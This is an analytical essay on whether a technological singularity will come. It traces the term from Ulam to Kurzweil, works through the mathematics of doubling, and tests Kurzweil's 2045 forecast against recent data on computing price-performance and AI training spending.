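# Whether the technological singularity will be reached, and whether accelerating doublings would drive it

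## What is a technological singularity, and what can doublings do?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life in unpredictable ways. Its best-known advocate, the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil, expects it around 2045. He argues that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled repeatedly, and he expects further doublings to make machines more intelligent than humans. Critics reply that rising complexity, human irrationality and slow institutions will use up the gains before runaway change begins. Some of the disagreement arises because both sides use the words "singularity" and "exponential" loosely.

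### Four meanings of one word

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam gave no date or equation and did not suggest that thinking machines were involved. In complex analysis, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value near an essential singularity, whereas people now assume the phrase means a rise to infinity. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann worried that the industrial revolution had relied on ever more geographical and political room, and that this room had run out. Ulam's sentence probably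 expresses a related worry about the strain that ordinary progress puts on human affairs.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, though quotations sometimes omit his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

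This argument depends mostly on its definition. A machine that beats every human at everything also beats them at design, but that doesn't tell us how much better its successor will be or how long the successor will take to build. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the explosion could die out. Good also had to explain how the first machine would come to be built. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He gave no evidence for the factor of two. He also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would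 be built before the end of the twentieth century, but none was.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, took up both men's ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium (Vinge, 1993). He complained that von Neumann seemed to be thinking only of normal progress, and that Good had seen the runaway without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He thought it might come from computers that "wake up", from large networks together with their users, from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the brain. He expected it to speed everything up, by analogy with evolution. Natural selection has to try out each solution in the world, while humans can test possibilities in their heads and so solve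 many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such mental trials at much higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and us.

Vinge added a limit on prediction to the meaning of the word. He called the Singularity a point "where our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had felt this first, because they had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead and now found that careful extrapolation led to the unknowable quite soon. This is a claim about what forecasters can know, and a growth rate can neither prove nor disprove it. A mind whose thinking we cannot follow would make our forecasts fail even if nothing about it were growing particularly fast.

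Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open in October 2026. If it never came, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work. The world would then have very powerful machines that never woke up, and would probably remember the period as a golden age.

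He also distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong" superhumanity, a better kind of mind. A dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years of dog experience without reaching a human insight. The computer scientist Toby Walsh develops this into an objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, arguing that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess, so faster chips alone need not bring greater intelligence.

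The fourth and broadest meaning is Kurzweil's. He defines the Singularity as a period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Most "human" intelligence would by then be non-biological. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected machine intelligence to match human intelligence within 25 years, then far exceed it, and finally join with it in an "intimate merger". *Reinventing humanity* (2006), an article in the magazine The Futurist, again made the combination of human brain power and computer power central to the idea. The Singularity in this sense has no sharp boundary, and Kurzweil does not think it stops us from predicting what follows. He describes that future in some detail, including tiny robots in our bodies and brains, an end to pollution and poverty, and much longer lives. This is hard to reconcile with Vinge's view, which implies that such a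 description should be impossible.

None of the four accounts requires a mathematical infinity. Ulam reported that human affairs appeared to be nearing some kind of break. Good's explosion requires machines to get far ahead of people, but only by a finite amount. Vinge's limit is the point where human understanding fails. In the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil's comparison with a black hole relies on how it distorts matter and energy moving towards it, not on an infinite quantity at its centre. He uses the comparison to picture institutions already changing as the event approaches.

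Later writers have tended to conflate the meanings. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues say that later authors renamed Good's intelligence explosion "the Singularity", citing Vinge and Kurzweil. That is a fair reading of Vinge but less fair to Kurzweil, who relies on long trends in computing that began well before any machine could design its successor. The difference affects what counts as evidence. Showing that nothing can grow to infinity would refute none of the four. Steady improvement in chips gives Kurzweil some support but is little evidence about whether Good's explosion would happen.

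### What a steady doubling does

The doubling time of a quantity is how long it takes to double. Something that doubles every year is 2 times its original size after one year, 4 times after two, 1,024 times after ten and about a million times after twenty. If it instead grew every year by the same amount as in the first year, it would be 21 times its original size after twenty years. With a doubling time of two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law for the number of transistors on a chip, it takes twenty years to grow about a thousandfold and forty to grow about a millionfold.

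Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential, and exponential growth has no special date built into it. Kurzweil puts us near the "knee" of the exponential curve, where a flat line seems to turn upwards, but the position of the knee depends on how much of the curve one draws. On a chart of twenty yearly doublings, the line stays near the bottom until about year 15, when it reaches 3 percent of its final height. On a chart of only the first ten years, the same quantity reaches 3 percent of that chart's final height in year 5, so the knee seems to be there. Steady doubling therefore cannot by itself date a singularity, and a date such as 2045 has to come from a threshold that somebody chooses.

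Whether growth looks exponential also depends on the scale. Walsh points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if one measures intelligence on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts as an equal step. This matters little for computing, because operations per second are a natural unit. Intelligence has no such unit, so "intelligence doubles every year" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what counts as twice as much intelligence.

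### Three ways to keep doubling

Growth follows a different pattern once the doubling time can shrink. For example, three quantities might start at the same size and each take one year to double for the first time.

The first keeps that doubling time. By year 5 it has doubled 5 times and is 32 times its original size.

In the second case, the nth doubling takes 1/n years, so the first takes a year, the second six months, the third four months and the fourth three. The total time in years is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, a sum that grows more and more slowly but eventually passes any number. By year 5, the quantity has doubled 82 times, with the last doubling taking about four and a half days. It is then about 5 followed by 24 zeros times its original size, but it is still finite and remains so at every later date.

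In the third, each doubling takes half as long as the last: a year, six months, three months, about six weeks. The total time in years is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which gets as close to 2 as you like but never reaches it, so infinitely many doublings would fit within two years. The twentieth would finish about one minute before the end of the second year, and the next would take thirty seconds.

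| Time elapsed | Constant doubling time | nth doubling takes 1/n years | Each doubling takes half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 doubling (2 times) | 1 doubling (2 times) | 1 doubling (2 times) |
| 1.5 years | 1 doubling | 2 doublings (4 times) | 2 doublings (4 times) |
| 1.75 years | 1 doubling | 2 doublings | 3 doublings (8 times) |
| 2 years | 2 doublings (4 times) | 3 doublings (8 times) | no finite value |
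| 3 years | 3 doublings (8 times) | 10 doublings (1,024 times) | |
| 4 years | 4 doublings (16 times) | 30 doublings (about a billion times) | |
| 5 years | 5 doublings (32 times) | 82 doublings (about 5 × 10²⁴ times) | |

The constant doubling time gives exponential growth. The sequence of 1/n years gives super-exponential growth, meaning that the doubling time keeps shrinking, but the quantity stays finite at every date. Only the sequence of halved times leads to a finite-time singularity, the mathematician's term for a modelled quantity going to infinity at a definite date. Walsh contrasts 2^t, which grows exponentially with time t and is finite at every date, with 1/(1−t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The quantity with halved doubling times follows the second formula, stretched so that it becomes infinite at year 2. Walsh notes that many proponents of a technological singularity argue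 only for exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity.

The two accelerating quantities are identical for the first eighteen months, doubling in a year and then again in six months. They first differ at the third doubling, which takes four months in one case and three in the other. Real measurements of technology are noisy and often cover only a handful of doublings, so shrinking doubling times are decent evidence for super-exponential growth but rather weak evidence that a finite-time singularity is coming.

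No physical quantity could follow the third curve to infinity, because energy, materials or something else would run out first. The formula must therefore stop applying by the date at which it goes to infinity, but on that curve the quantity has already grown a millionfold with a minute to go. Even plain exponential growth reaches a millionfold in twenty years, and that much growth might well be enough to transform human life.

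Halving can also limit growth. Walsh describes an AI system that improves itself forever, with each improvement half the size of the one before. If the first adds half of the system's original ability, the next adds a quarter, then an eighth, and the system never exceeds twice its original ability. The same sequence led to infinity when the terms were waiting times. We can therefore conclude very little from a machine's ability to improve itself until we also know how large the improvements are and how long each one takes.

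Which of these shapes real technology will follow is an empirical question. The case for a technological singularity depends on several things, each of which could fail separately. It depends on whether computing power keeps doubling, and whether more computing yields more capable machines or only Vinge's faster dog. It also depends on whether more capable machines would speed up research enough to shorten the next doubling, and how far the process is held back by harder problems, human judgement and slow institutions. Kurzweil's transformation could perhaps survive fairly weak feedback from machines into research, given enough decades of steady doubling, but Good's explosion depends almost entirely on that feedback.

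## How does Kurzweil get from doublings to 2045?

Kurzweil's argument for 2045 has four premises:

1. Each stage of evolution, including the evolution of technology, supplies better tools for the next, so progress speeds up.
2. When one computing technology reaches its limits another takes over, so computing power keeps doubling.
3. A human brain performs a certain number of calculations per second, and a $1,000 computer will match it by the early 2020s.
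4. Software that uses this hardware as well as a brain does will follow by the end of the 2020s.

He then chooses how far machines must surpass all human brains combined before he calls it a Singularity, and calculates when they will reach that point.

### Why progress should speed up

Kurzweil calls the claim about tools the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. DNA gave evolution a way to record the results of its experiments, which made later experiments faster. Similarly, engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. He adds a second feedback loop, in which computers become better value, people spend more on improving them, and the growth rate itself rises.

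Better tools speed up progress only if the next problem isn't harder by the same factor. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves later based their objection on this point. Kurzweil instead answers the objection that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as it does when rabbits fill a new habitat. He replies that technology draws on its own growing stock of designs and on human ingenuity in changing markets, and that neither will reach a limit soon. He grants that matter and energy limit computation, but doesn't expect this to be a constraint for a couple of centuries. He doesn't seem to me to address the more ordinary danger that a technology can stall long before it reaches the limits of physics, if the next improvement costs more than anyone will pay.

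His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. On a scale where steady doubling gives a straight line, the points curved upwards. He reads the chart as showing that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he adds that it took ninety years for $1,000 to buy the first million instructions per second, and that the industry now adds another million every day. This is weaker evidence than the chart, because a quantity that keeps doubling every year also adds a million a day once it reaches about 500 million.

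The machines on the chart belong to five families: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil thinks each family follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off, and that the next family takes over as the old one flattens. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to continue the trend. Four transitions in a century are decent evidence that computing hasn't depended on a single technology, but they don't explain why a successor must be ready each time.

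### The equations

Kurzweil turns the feedback into a small model. V is the speed of computing that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, t is time, and C₁ and C₂ are constants:

V = C₁W

W = C₂ ∫ V dt

The first equation makes speed proportional to knowledge. The second makes knowledge pile up at a rate proportional to speed. Together they give

dW/dt = C₁C₂W

so knowledge grows in proportion to the knowledge already there. Given some knowledge to start from, that is exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 0.69/(C₁C₂). Speed follows knowledge and doubles at the same pace.

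To get acceleration, he adds spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially by itself. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N × V, the total amount of computing, and the equation becomes

dW/dt = C₁C₂NW

The growth rate is now proportional to spending. Suppose spending doubles every ten years and computing speed doubles in two years at the start. Ten years later the doubling time is one year, after twenty years six months, and after thirty years three months. If spending starts at 1 and grows at the rate g, the full solution is

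W = W₀ exp[(C₁C₂/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

where W₀ is the starting stock of knowledge. This has an exponential inside an exponential, which is why Kurzweil calls the growth double exponential. The solution he prints is slightly wrong: it simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², whose growth rate rises by equal steps and doesn't double. His assumptions do give what he claims, though, and so does the separate formula he fits to the twentieth-century machines:

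calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This curve has a doubling time of about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2045. Its growth rate rises slowly, doubling about every 57 years.

Growth that gradual is hard to reconcile with the model. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil contrasts the handful of computer projects in the 1940s with an industry whose yearly revenue exceeded a trillion dollars by 2005. Spending must have risen many thousandfold, and in the model the growth rate should have risen by the same factor. By his own figures, the doubling time fell from three years to one, so the growth rate only tripled. Perhaps most of the extra money was needed just to keep up the pace, because each doubling cost more than the last. The equations have no term for this rising cost, or for the human researchers who did nearly all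 the designing.

### Why the curve never reaches infinity

Kurzweil wrote in both 2001 and 2005 that growth rates would stay finite but be so large that the change would look like a rupture to people without enhanced minds. He gives the example of scientists who become a million times more intelligent and think a million times faster, and who would make a century of progress in an hour. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he again calls the word "singularity" a metaphor.

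Kurzweil's double exponential is finite at every date because he assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge. He calls that assumption conservative, because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. For example, a better circuit and a better processor design each multiply speed by some factor. If every new unit of knowledge doubled the speed, and faster computers produced knowledge proportionally faster, each unit would take half as long as the last, and growth would reach a finite-time singularity.

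A small change in the other direction removes the exponential growth. If speed rises only with the square root of knowledge, because good ideas become scarcer, speed goes up by the same amount each year and each doubling takes longer than the last. Steady doubling is the borderline case, and Kurzweil assumes it by making speed proportional to knowledge (V = C₁W).

### Twenty thousand years of progress

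Kurzweil also thinks that, across technology as a whole, the rate of "paradigm shift", meaning how often a fundamentally new approach replaces an old one, doubles about every ten years. He concludes that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

The figure comes from simple addition. If progress runs at one year per year in 2000 and doubles each decade, it runs at 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. Counting each decade at its final rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress for the century. The same method gives about 20 years for the twentieth century, which matches his 2005 figure, and about 10,000 years for the first ninety years of the twenty-first, which matches what he told an audience in San Francisco (Kurzweil (2005), in *Kurzweil's Law*). This method overcounts because the rate reaches each value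 only at the end of a decade. With smooth growth, the total for the twenty-first century is nearer 15,000 years.

That correction matters much less than the assumed doubling time. Half of the 20,460 years of progress fall in the 2090s, after nine earlier doublings have each taken ten years. If the rate doubled every twenty years instead, the century would bring about 900 years of progress. So one would want good evidence for the ten-year doubling time.

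### The countdown charts

Kurzweil's evidence for this wider acceleration is a set of charts in *The Singularity Is Near*, two of them titled "Countdown to Singularity". Each point is a milestone, such as the Cambrian explosion, agriculture or the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago it happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. In the main version both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The points fall close to a straight line, from the two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

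A list that runs up to the present tends to give such a line almost regardless of what happened. The gap after an event can't be longer than the event's age, so recent events can only have short gaps. If someone picks one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million, one from 10 million and so on, the gaps are 900 million years, 90 million and 9 million, and the points form a perfect line. The person choosing only has to remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past, as people do, so a scholar in 1500 could have drawn a similar line ending in 1500. Life began roughly four billion years ago and the personal computer appeared roughly thirty years before the book, and in both of these examples from Kurzweil the gap is about half the event's age.

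The straight line also doesn't suit Kurzweil's purpose, because exponential growth would curve on two logarithmic axes. When each gap between events is a fixed fraction of the event's age, the gaps shrink to zero at the date from which ages are counted, here the date of the chart. Taken literally, the chart would place a finite-time singularity in about 2005.

The rate of paradigm shifts also can't have doubled every decade far into the past. Three hundred years contain thirty doublings, which would multiply the rate by about a billion. If a paradigm shift takes a few years now, one would have taken a few billion years in 1700, but Kurzweil himself says that shifts took only a century or two by the year 1000. He allows for this by adding that the acceleration has itself accelerated. But then the ten-year doubling describes only recent decades, for which the charts have a handful of points.

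Kurzweil knew that people would suspect his choice of events, so in *The Singularity Is Near* he combined fifteen lists from other sources, among them the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He found the same line with more scatter. The physicist Theodore Modis grouped the events into 28 clusters, and these followed the line too. This rules out the suspicion that Kurzweil picked events to suit himself, but not a bias that all the list-makers share. Several of them study human origins, so their lists concentrate on the last few million years. The clusters include the first orangutan and the split between chimpanzees and humans, which are milestones mainly for a species on that branch of the evolutionary tree. Modis himself thinks real growth follows a logistic curve, which looks exponential early on and then flattens.

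I still think change has sped up. Technology plainly changes faster than anatomy, and the charts would show a flat row of points if the events were evenly spaced through time. But we can't tell from the charts how fast the acceleration is, and the 20,000-year figure depends on that rate.

### When no successor arrives

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson offers transport as a counterexample to the general law. Trains replaced horses, aeroplanes overtook trains, and in 1969 a rocket carried people to the Moon. A chart of top speeds drawn that year would have shown one technology taking over from another, much as Kurzweil saw in computing. Yet airliners still cruise at about the speed they did in the 1960s. The Moon rocket was built with better tools than any earlier vehicle, but better tools weren't enough to produce the next leap in speed.

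Kurzweil could reply that the law holds for information technologies. In 2001 he said it applied to all technology but could be measured precisely in technologies based on information, and in 2024 he stated it as a law about information technologies such as computing. This narrower claim fits the evidence better but weakens his argument. If the law fails for transport, then computing doesn't double merely because it is an evolutionary process, and we need some other reason to expect the doubling to continue.

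His other reply is that everything important will turn into information technology. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) expects table-top machines in the 2020s that make almost any product from cheap raw materials by rearranging molecules. Manufacturing would then improve as fast as computing. No such machine is on sale in 2026, so this reply still depends on another forecast.

### How much computing is a brain?

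The argument for 2045 doesn't need a general law if computing alone keeps doubling, but it does need an estimate of the brain's computing capacity. In 2001 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He called this estimate conservatively high. He also reported that the roboticist Hans Moravec and others thought an efficient simulation would need only about a thousandth of the computing that the neurons could theoretically perform.

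By 2005 Kurzweil's figure was 10¹⁶ for a machine that does what all the brain's regions do, though he noted that some estimates were 100 times lower, at 10¹⁴. He thought copying a particular person's brain with its memories would require more, perhaps 10¹⁹. Going from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹ takes about seventeen doublings.

Kurzweil argues that even errors of several powers of ten shift his dates by only a few years. The size of the shift depends on the doubling time. A hundredfold error is about 6.6 doublings, or three years if computing doubles every five months and nine years if it doubles every sixteen. The 2001 projection also switches units in 2000, from ordinary calculations to the simpler ones used in neural networks, which Kurzweil took to be at least 100 times cheaper. He estimated that this brings the dates forward by about six years. In the projection, $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing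 around 2023 and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049.

### Where the software comes from

Kurzweil has always said that hardware isn't enough. In 2001 and 2005 he expected the software to come mainly from studying the brain. Scanners would record its connections in ever finer detail, eventually from inside using robots the size of blood cells, and researchers would turn the recordings into working models. His best example was Lloyd Watts's model of part of the human auditory system, which could locate and identify sounds in real time. He also argued that the task was smaller than it looks. He estimated that the genetic instructions for the brain's initial design, with repetition removed, take up about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time.

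In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and that researchers had modelled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. The research group AI Impacts examined this step in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) and found that he never measures the growth of understanding in years or compares it with the growth of hardware. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly argues that data about the brain may be growing exponentially while understanding grows much more slowly.

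In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil relies instead on deep learning, in which large networks of simple units adjust themselves to examples. He describes it as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, and it doesn't require anyone to decode the neocortex first. According to The New Republic's *The Prophet*, he also expects machine-learning systems to improve themselves by designing more powerful networks.

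The new route has an obvious advantage over the old one, because it had already produced systems such as GPT-4 when Kurzweil wrote. But he kept the same dates. Since 1999 he has predicted that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges conversing with it in text won't be able to tell it from a person. Since 2005 he has predicted the singularity for 2045. He may have foreseen the outcome despite being wrong about the method. The unchanged dates also suggest that he based them mostly on the hardware curve and little on the software argument.

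### Working out the date

AI Impacts reconstructed the calculation from the 2005 book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world by then spends $10¹² a year on computing, up from $10¹¹ when Kurzweil wrote. That pays for a billion purchases of $1,000 each, so one year's new computers perform at least

10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second

although Kurzweil's range extends to 10²⁹. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each also come to 10²⁶. A single year's production of computers would therefore match the whole of humanity in the early 2030s.

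Kurzweil thinks this expansion of our intelligence is too small to call the Singularity. He places the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, the capacity of all human brains combined. A year's production, at a trillion dollars, would be a billion times that, or 10³⁵ calculations per second.

Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ for the same money takes a billionfold improvement, or about 30 doublings. To fit these into the 13 years between 2032 and 2045, computing would have to double about every five months. Nothing in Kurzweil's data is that fast. On his fitted curve from 2001, the doubling time is still about eight months in 2045, and a billionfold improvement takes almost 23 years.

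The reconstruction's starting point may be too low. Kurzweil also said in 2005 that $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing by 2020 and about a thousand brains' worth, or 10¹⁹ calculations per second, by 2030. The 2030 figure is a hundred times the one in the reconstruction. The target is about 23 doublings above it, which would take until 2045 at one doubling every eight months. His date is therefore roughly consistent with his own curve if we start from the higher figure.

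The 2045 date isn't consistent with a constant doubling time equal to the one Kurzweil now reports. In 2024 he put the doubling time at about sixteen months, which fits his statement that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. The table shows when $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second under different doubling times.

| Constant doubling time | Starting from 10¹⁷ in 2032 | Starting from 10¹⁹ in 2030 |
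|---|---|---|
| 5.2 months | 2045 | 2040 |
| 8 months | 2052 | 2045 |
| 1 year | 2062 | 2053 |
| 16 months | 2072 | 2061 |
| 1.4 years | 2074 | 2063 |

With a constant doubling time of 1.4 years, the 30 doublings take about 42 years, so the trend Kurzweil describes in 2024 would complete them at least sixteen years after 2045. Kurzweil would answer that the doubling time will shrink, as his law says, but then the 2045 date depends on an acceleration that still has to happen.

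More spending could make up part of the difference. The calculation holds spending at a trillion dollars a year from 2030 to 2045. Ten times as much would have the same effect as a little over three doublings, which take about four years at sixteen months each. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil counts only the computers produced in a year, not all those in use, though the two numbers are probably close if computers last only a few years.

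The choice of threshold matters more. AI Impacts asks why matching all human brains in the early 2030s wouldn't already be a profound disruption, and suggests that a billion times that capacity makes more sense as an upper bound. Kurzweil gives no reason for choosing a billion over a million. A threshold of a million would need ten fewer doublings, so the date would come about four years earlier if computing doubles every five months, or thirteen years earlier if it doubles every sixteen.

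## Has computing power kept doubling, and can it continue?

"Computing power" can mean any of four quantities, which have very different doubling times. The first is the number of transistors on a chip, which Moore's law describes. The second is price-performance, the computation per second that a fixed sum buys after adjusting for inflation, and Kurzweil's argument relies on this one. The third is the computation used to train one AI model, and the fourth is the combined capacity of the world's AI chips. The last two can grow because chips improve or because companies buy more of them.

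### Four doubling times

Moore's law still holds reasonably well when measured by transistors per chip. GlobeChart's *Compute & Moore's Law* puts the growth between 1971 and 2024 at about 100 million times, or one doubling every two years. GlobeChart is an anonymous data site, but its figure is consistent with the chips from those years. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's Blackwell chip of 2024 has 208 billion. But chips have also become much larger. Intel's covered 12 square millimetres, while Blackwell consists of two pieces of silicon of roughly 800 square millimetres each. Transistor density therefore rose only about 700,000-fold, doubling about every 2.7 years.

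Speed per chip has grown somewhat faster than density. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.44 to 1.69 years, depending on the number format, while the size and bandwidth of their memory grew much more slowly. The research institute Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.3 years for 16-bit arithmetic across chips from several manufacturers. A processor sits idle part of the time when its memory can't supply data fast enough, so the real gains are probably smaller than the gains in specified speed.

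The table shows the transistor count alongside Kurzweil's 2024 figure for price-performance and recent measurements from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) and *Data Insights*.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | about 2 years | 1971–2024 | GlobeChart |
| Price-performance, best machine of its time | 16 months | published 2024 | Kurzweil |
| Price-performance, average AI chip sold | 1.7 years | since 2023 | Epoch AI |
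| Computation for a frontier training run | 5.2 months | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Capacity of AI chips sold per quarter | 9 months | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Total capacity of AI chips | 7 months | published January 2026 | Epoch AI |

If sales keep growing at their present rate, growth in the total will slow to that rate, because recent sales make up most of the total.

### Cheaper computing without acceleration

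Kurzweil's data show a slight acceleration. In his 2024 book, he says a dollar buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing as it did in 1959. Combined with his figure for growth since 2005, this implies that computing per dollar doubled about every twenty months on average from 1959 to 2005, and every sixteen months after that.

Kurzweil had expected much faster growth. According to his formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by about 2023. That required a dollar to buy about 220,000 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, roughly twenty times the growth he later reported. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) finds that his 2023 data fall two orders of magnitude short of the forecast.

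The independent series show even less sign of acceleration. In a 2001 study, the economist William Nordhaus traced the cost of computing back to the nineteenth century and found slow improvement until about the Second World War, then rapid growth. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* puts that growth at about tenfold every five years since 1940, a doubling time of 18 months. Much of the acceleration in Kurzweil's twentieth-century chart may therefore have happened only once, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. The same review cites 2008 work by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose figures imply that instructions per dollar doubled every 20 months and floating-point calculations per dollar every 28 months.

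Epoch AI measured recent progress by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose by 49 percent a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years is a short period for judging such an uneven trend, but a longer comparison gives the same pace. Nvidia's GB300 chip, which began selling in 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 from 2016, or one doubling every 1.7 years.

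Kurzweil's doubling time is sixteen months and Epoch AI's is twenty, partly because he follows the best machine of each period, while Epoch AI averages over purchases, mostly of Nvidia chips sold at high profit margins. Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. If competition reduced Nvidia's margins, buyers might gain a one-time extra doubling.

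The doubling time of price-performance has stayed at about one and a half to two years for most of the period since 1940. For Kurzweil's date to hold, it would have to fall to eight months or less. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on average AI chips bought about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ eight-bit calculations per second. At the pace Epoch AI reports, reaching 10¹⁶ will take another ten years, so Kurzweil's milestone of one human brain's computing power for $1,000 would come about twelve years late.

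### How much of the growth is spending?

Training computation appears to be growing as fast as Kurzweil needs. It has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. But price-performance rises by a factor of only 1.49 a year, and

5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4

so the computation that companies pay for would have to grow 3.4-fold a year even if chips never became cheaper. A fivefold rise is 2.3 doublings, of which cheaper chips supply about 0.6. Roughly three-quarters of the growth therefore comes from higher spending. Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year fits this well.

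Spending plays a smaller role in an earlier estimate. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, counting only the share of each chip's life that the run used up. That would still account for more than half of a fivefold annual rise in computing power. These shares are rough because the periods don't match exactly. But the computing power used in training runs has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, while a fixed budget that bought 49 percent more each year would have allowed only about an elevenfold increase over six years.

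Part of the extra spending goes on longer training runs, which use the same chips for more months. Epoch AI found that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year, and expects it to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Rather than train for longer than that, a company would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. If runs stop getting longer and nothing replaces that growth, a fivefold yearly rise in training compute becomes 3.6-fold, and the doubling time goes from 5.2 months to about 6.5.

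The world's chip supply is growing for similar reasons. The computing capacity sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Dividing that by 1.49, the yearly growth in capacity per dollar, gives spending growth of nearly 70 percent a year. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure at the same rate, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

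Spending of this kind can't outgrow the economy for long. Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. If that investment kept rising by 70 percent a year while the world economy grew by 5 percent a year, including inflation, it would pass 10 percent of world output in about five years and equal all of it in less than ten.

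The leading laboratories can postpone the problem by taking a larger share of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. If they start with 20 percent and quadruple their computing each year while world capacity triples, their share will reach about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require total investment to more than double every year, which would be feasible only if AI made the economy grow much faster. Believers in the singularity may well expect this, but the growth in computing would then depend on the economic transformation it is supposed to bring about.

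If spending leveled off rather than fell, companies could keep adding chips. The computation that a training budget buys would still grow, but it would double every 1.7 years instead of every five months.

### Shortages in 2026

The supply of AI chips is already tight. The hourly price of renting them rose about 30 percent during 2026, even though chip designs were still improving. Epoch AI attributes the rise partly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI.

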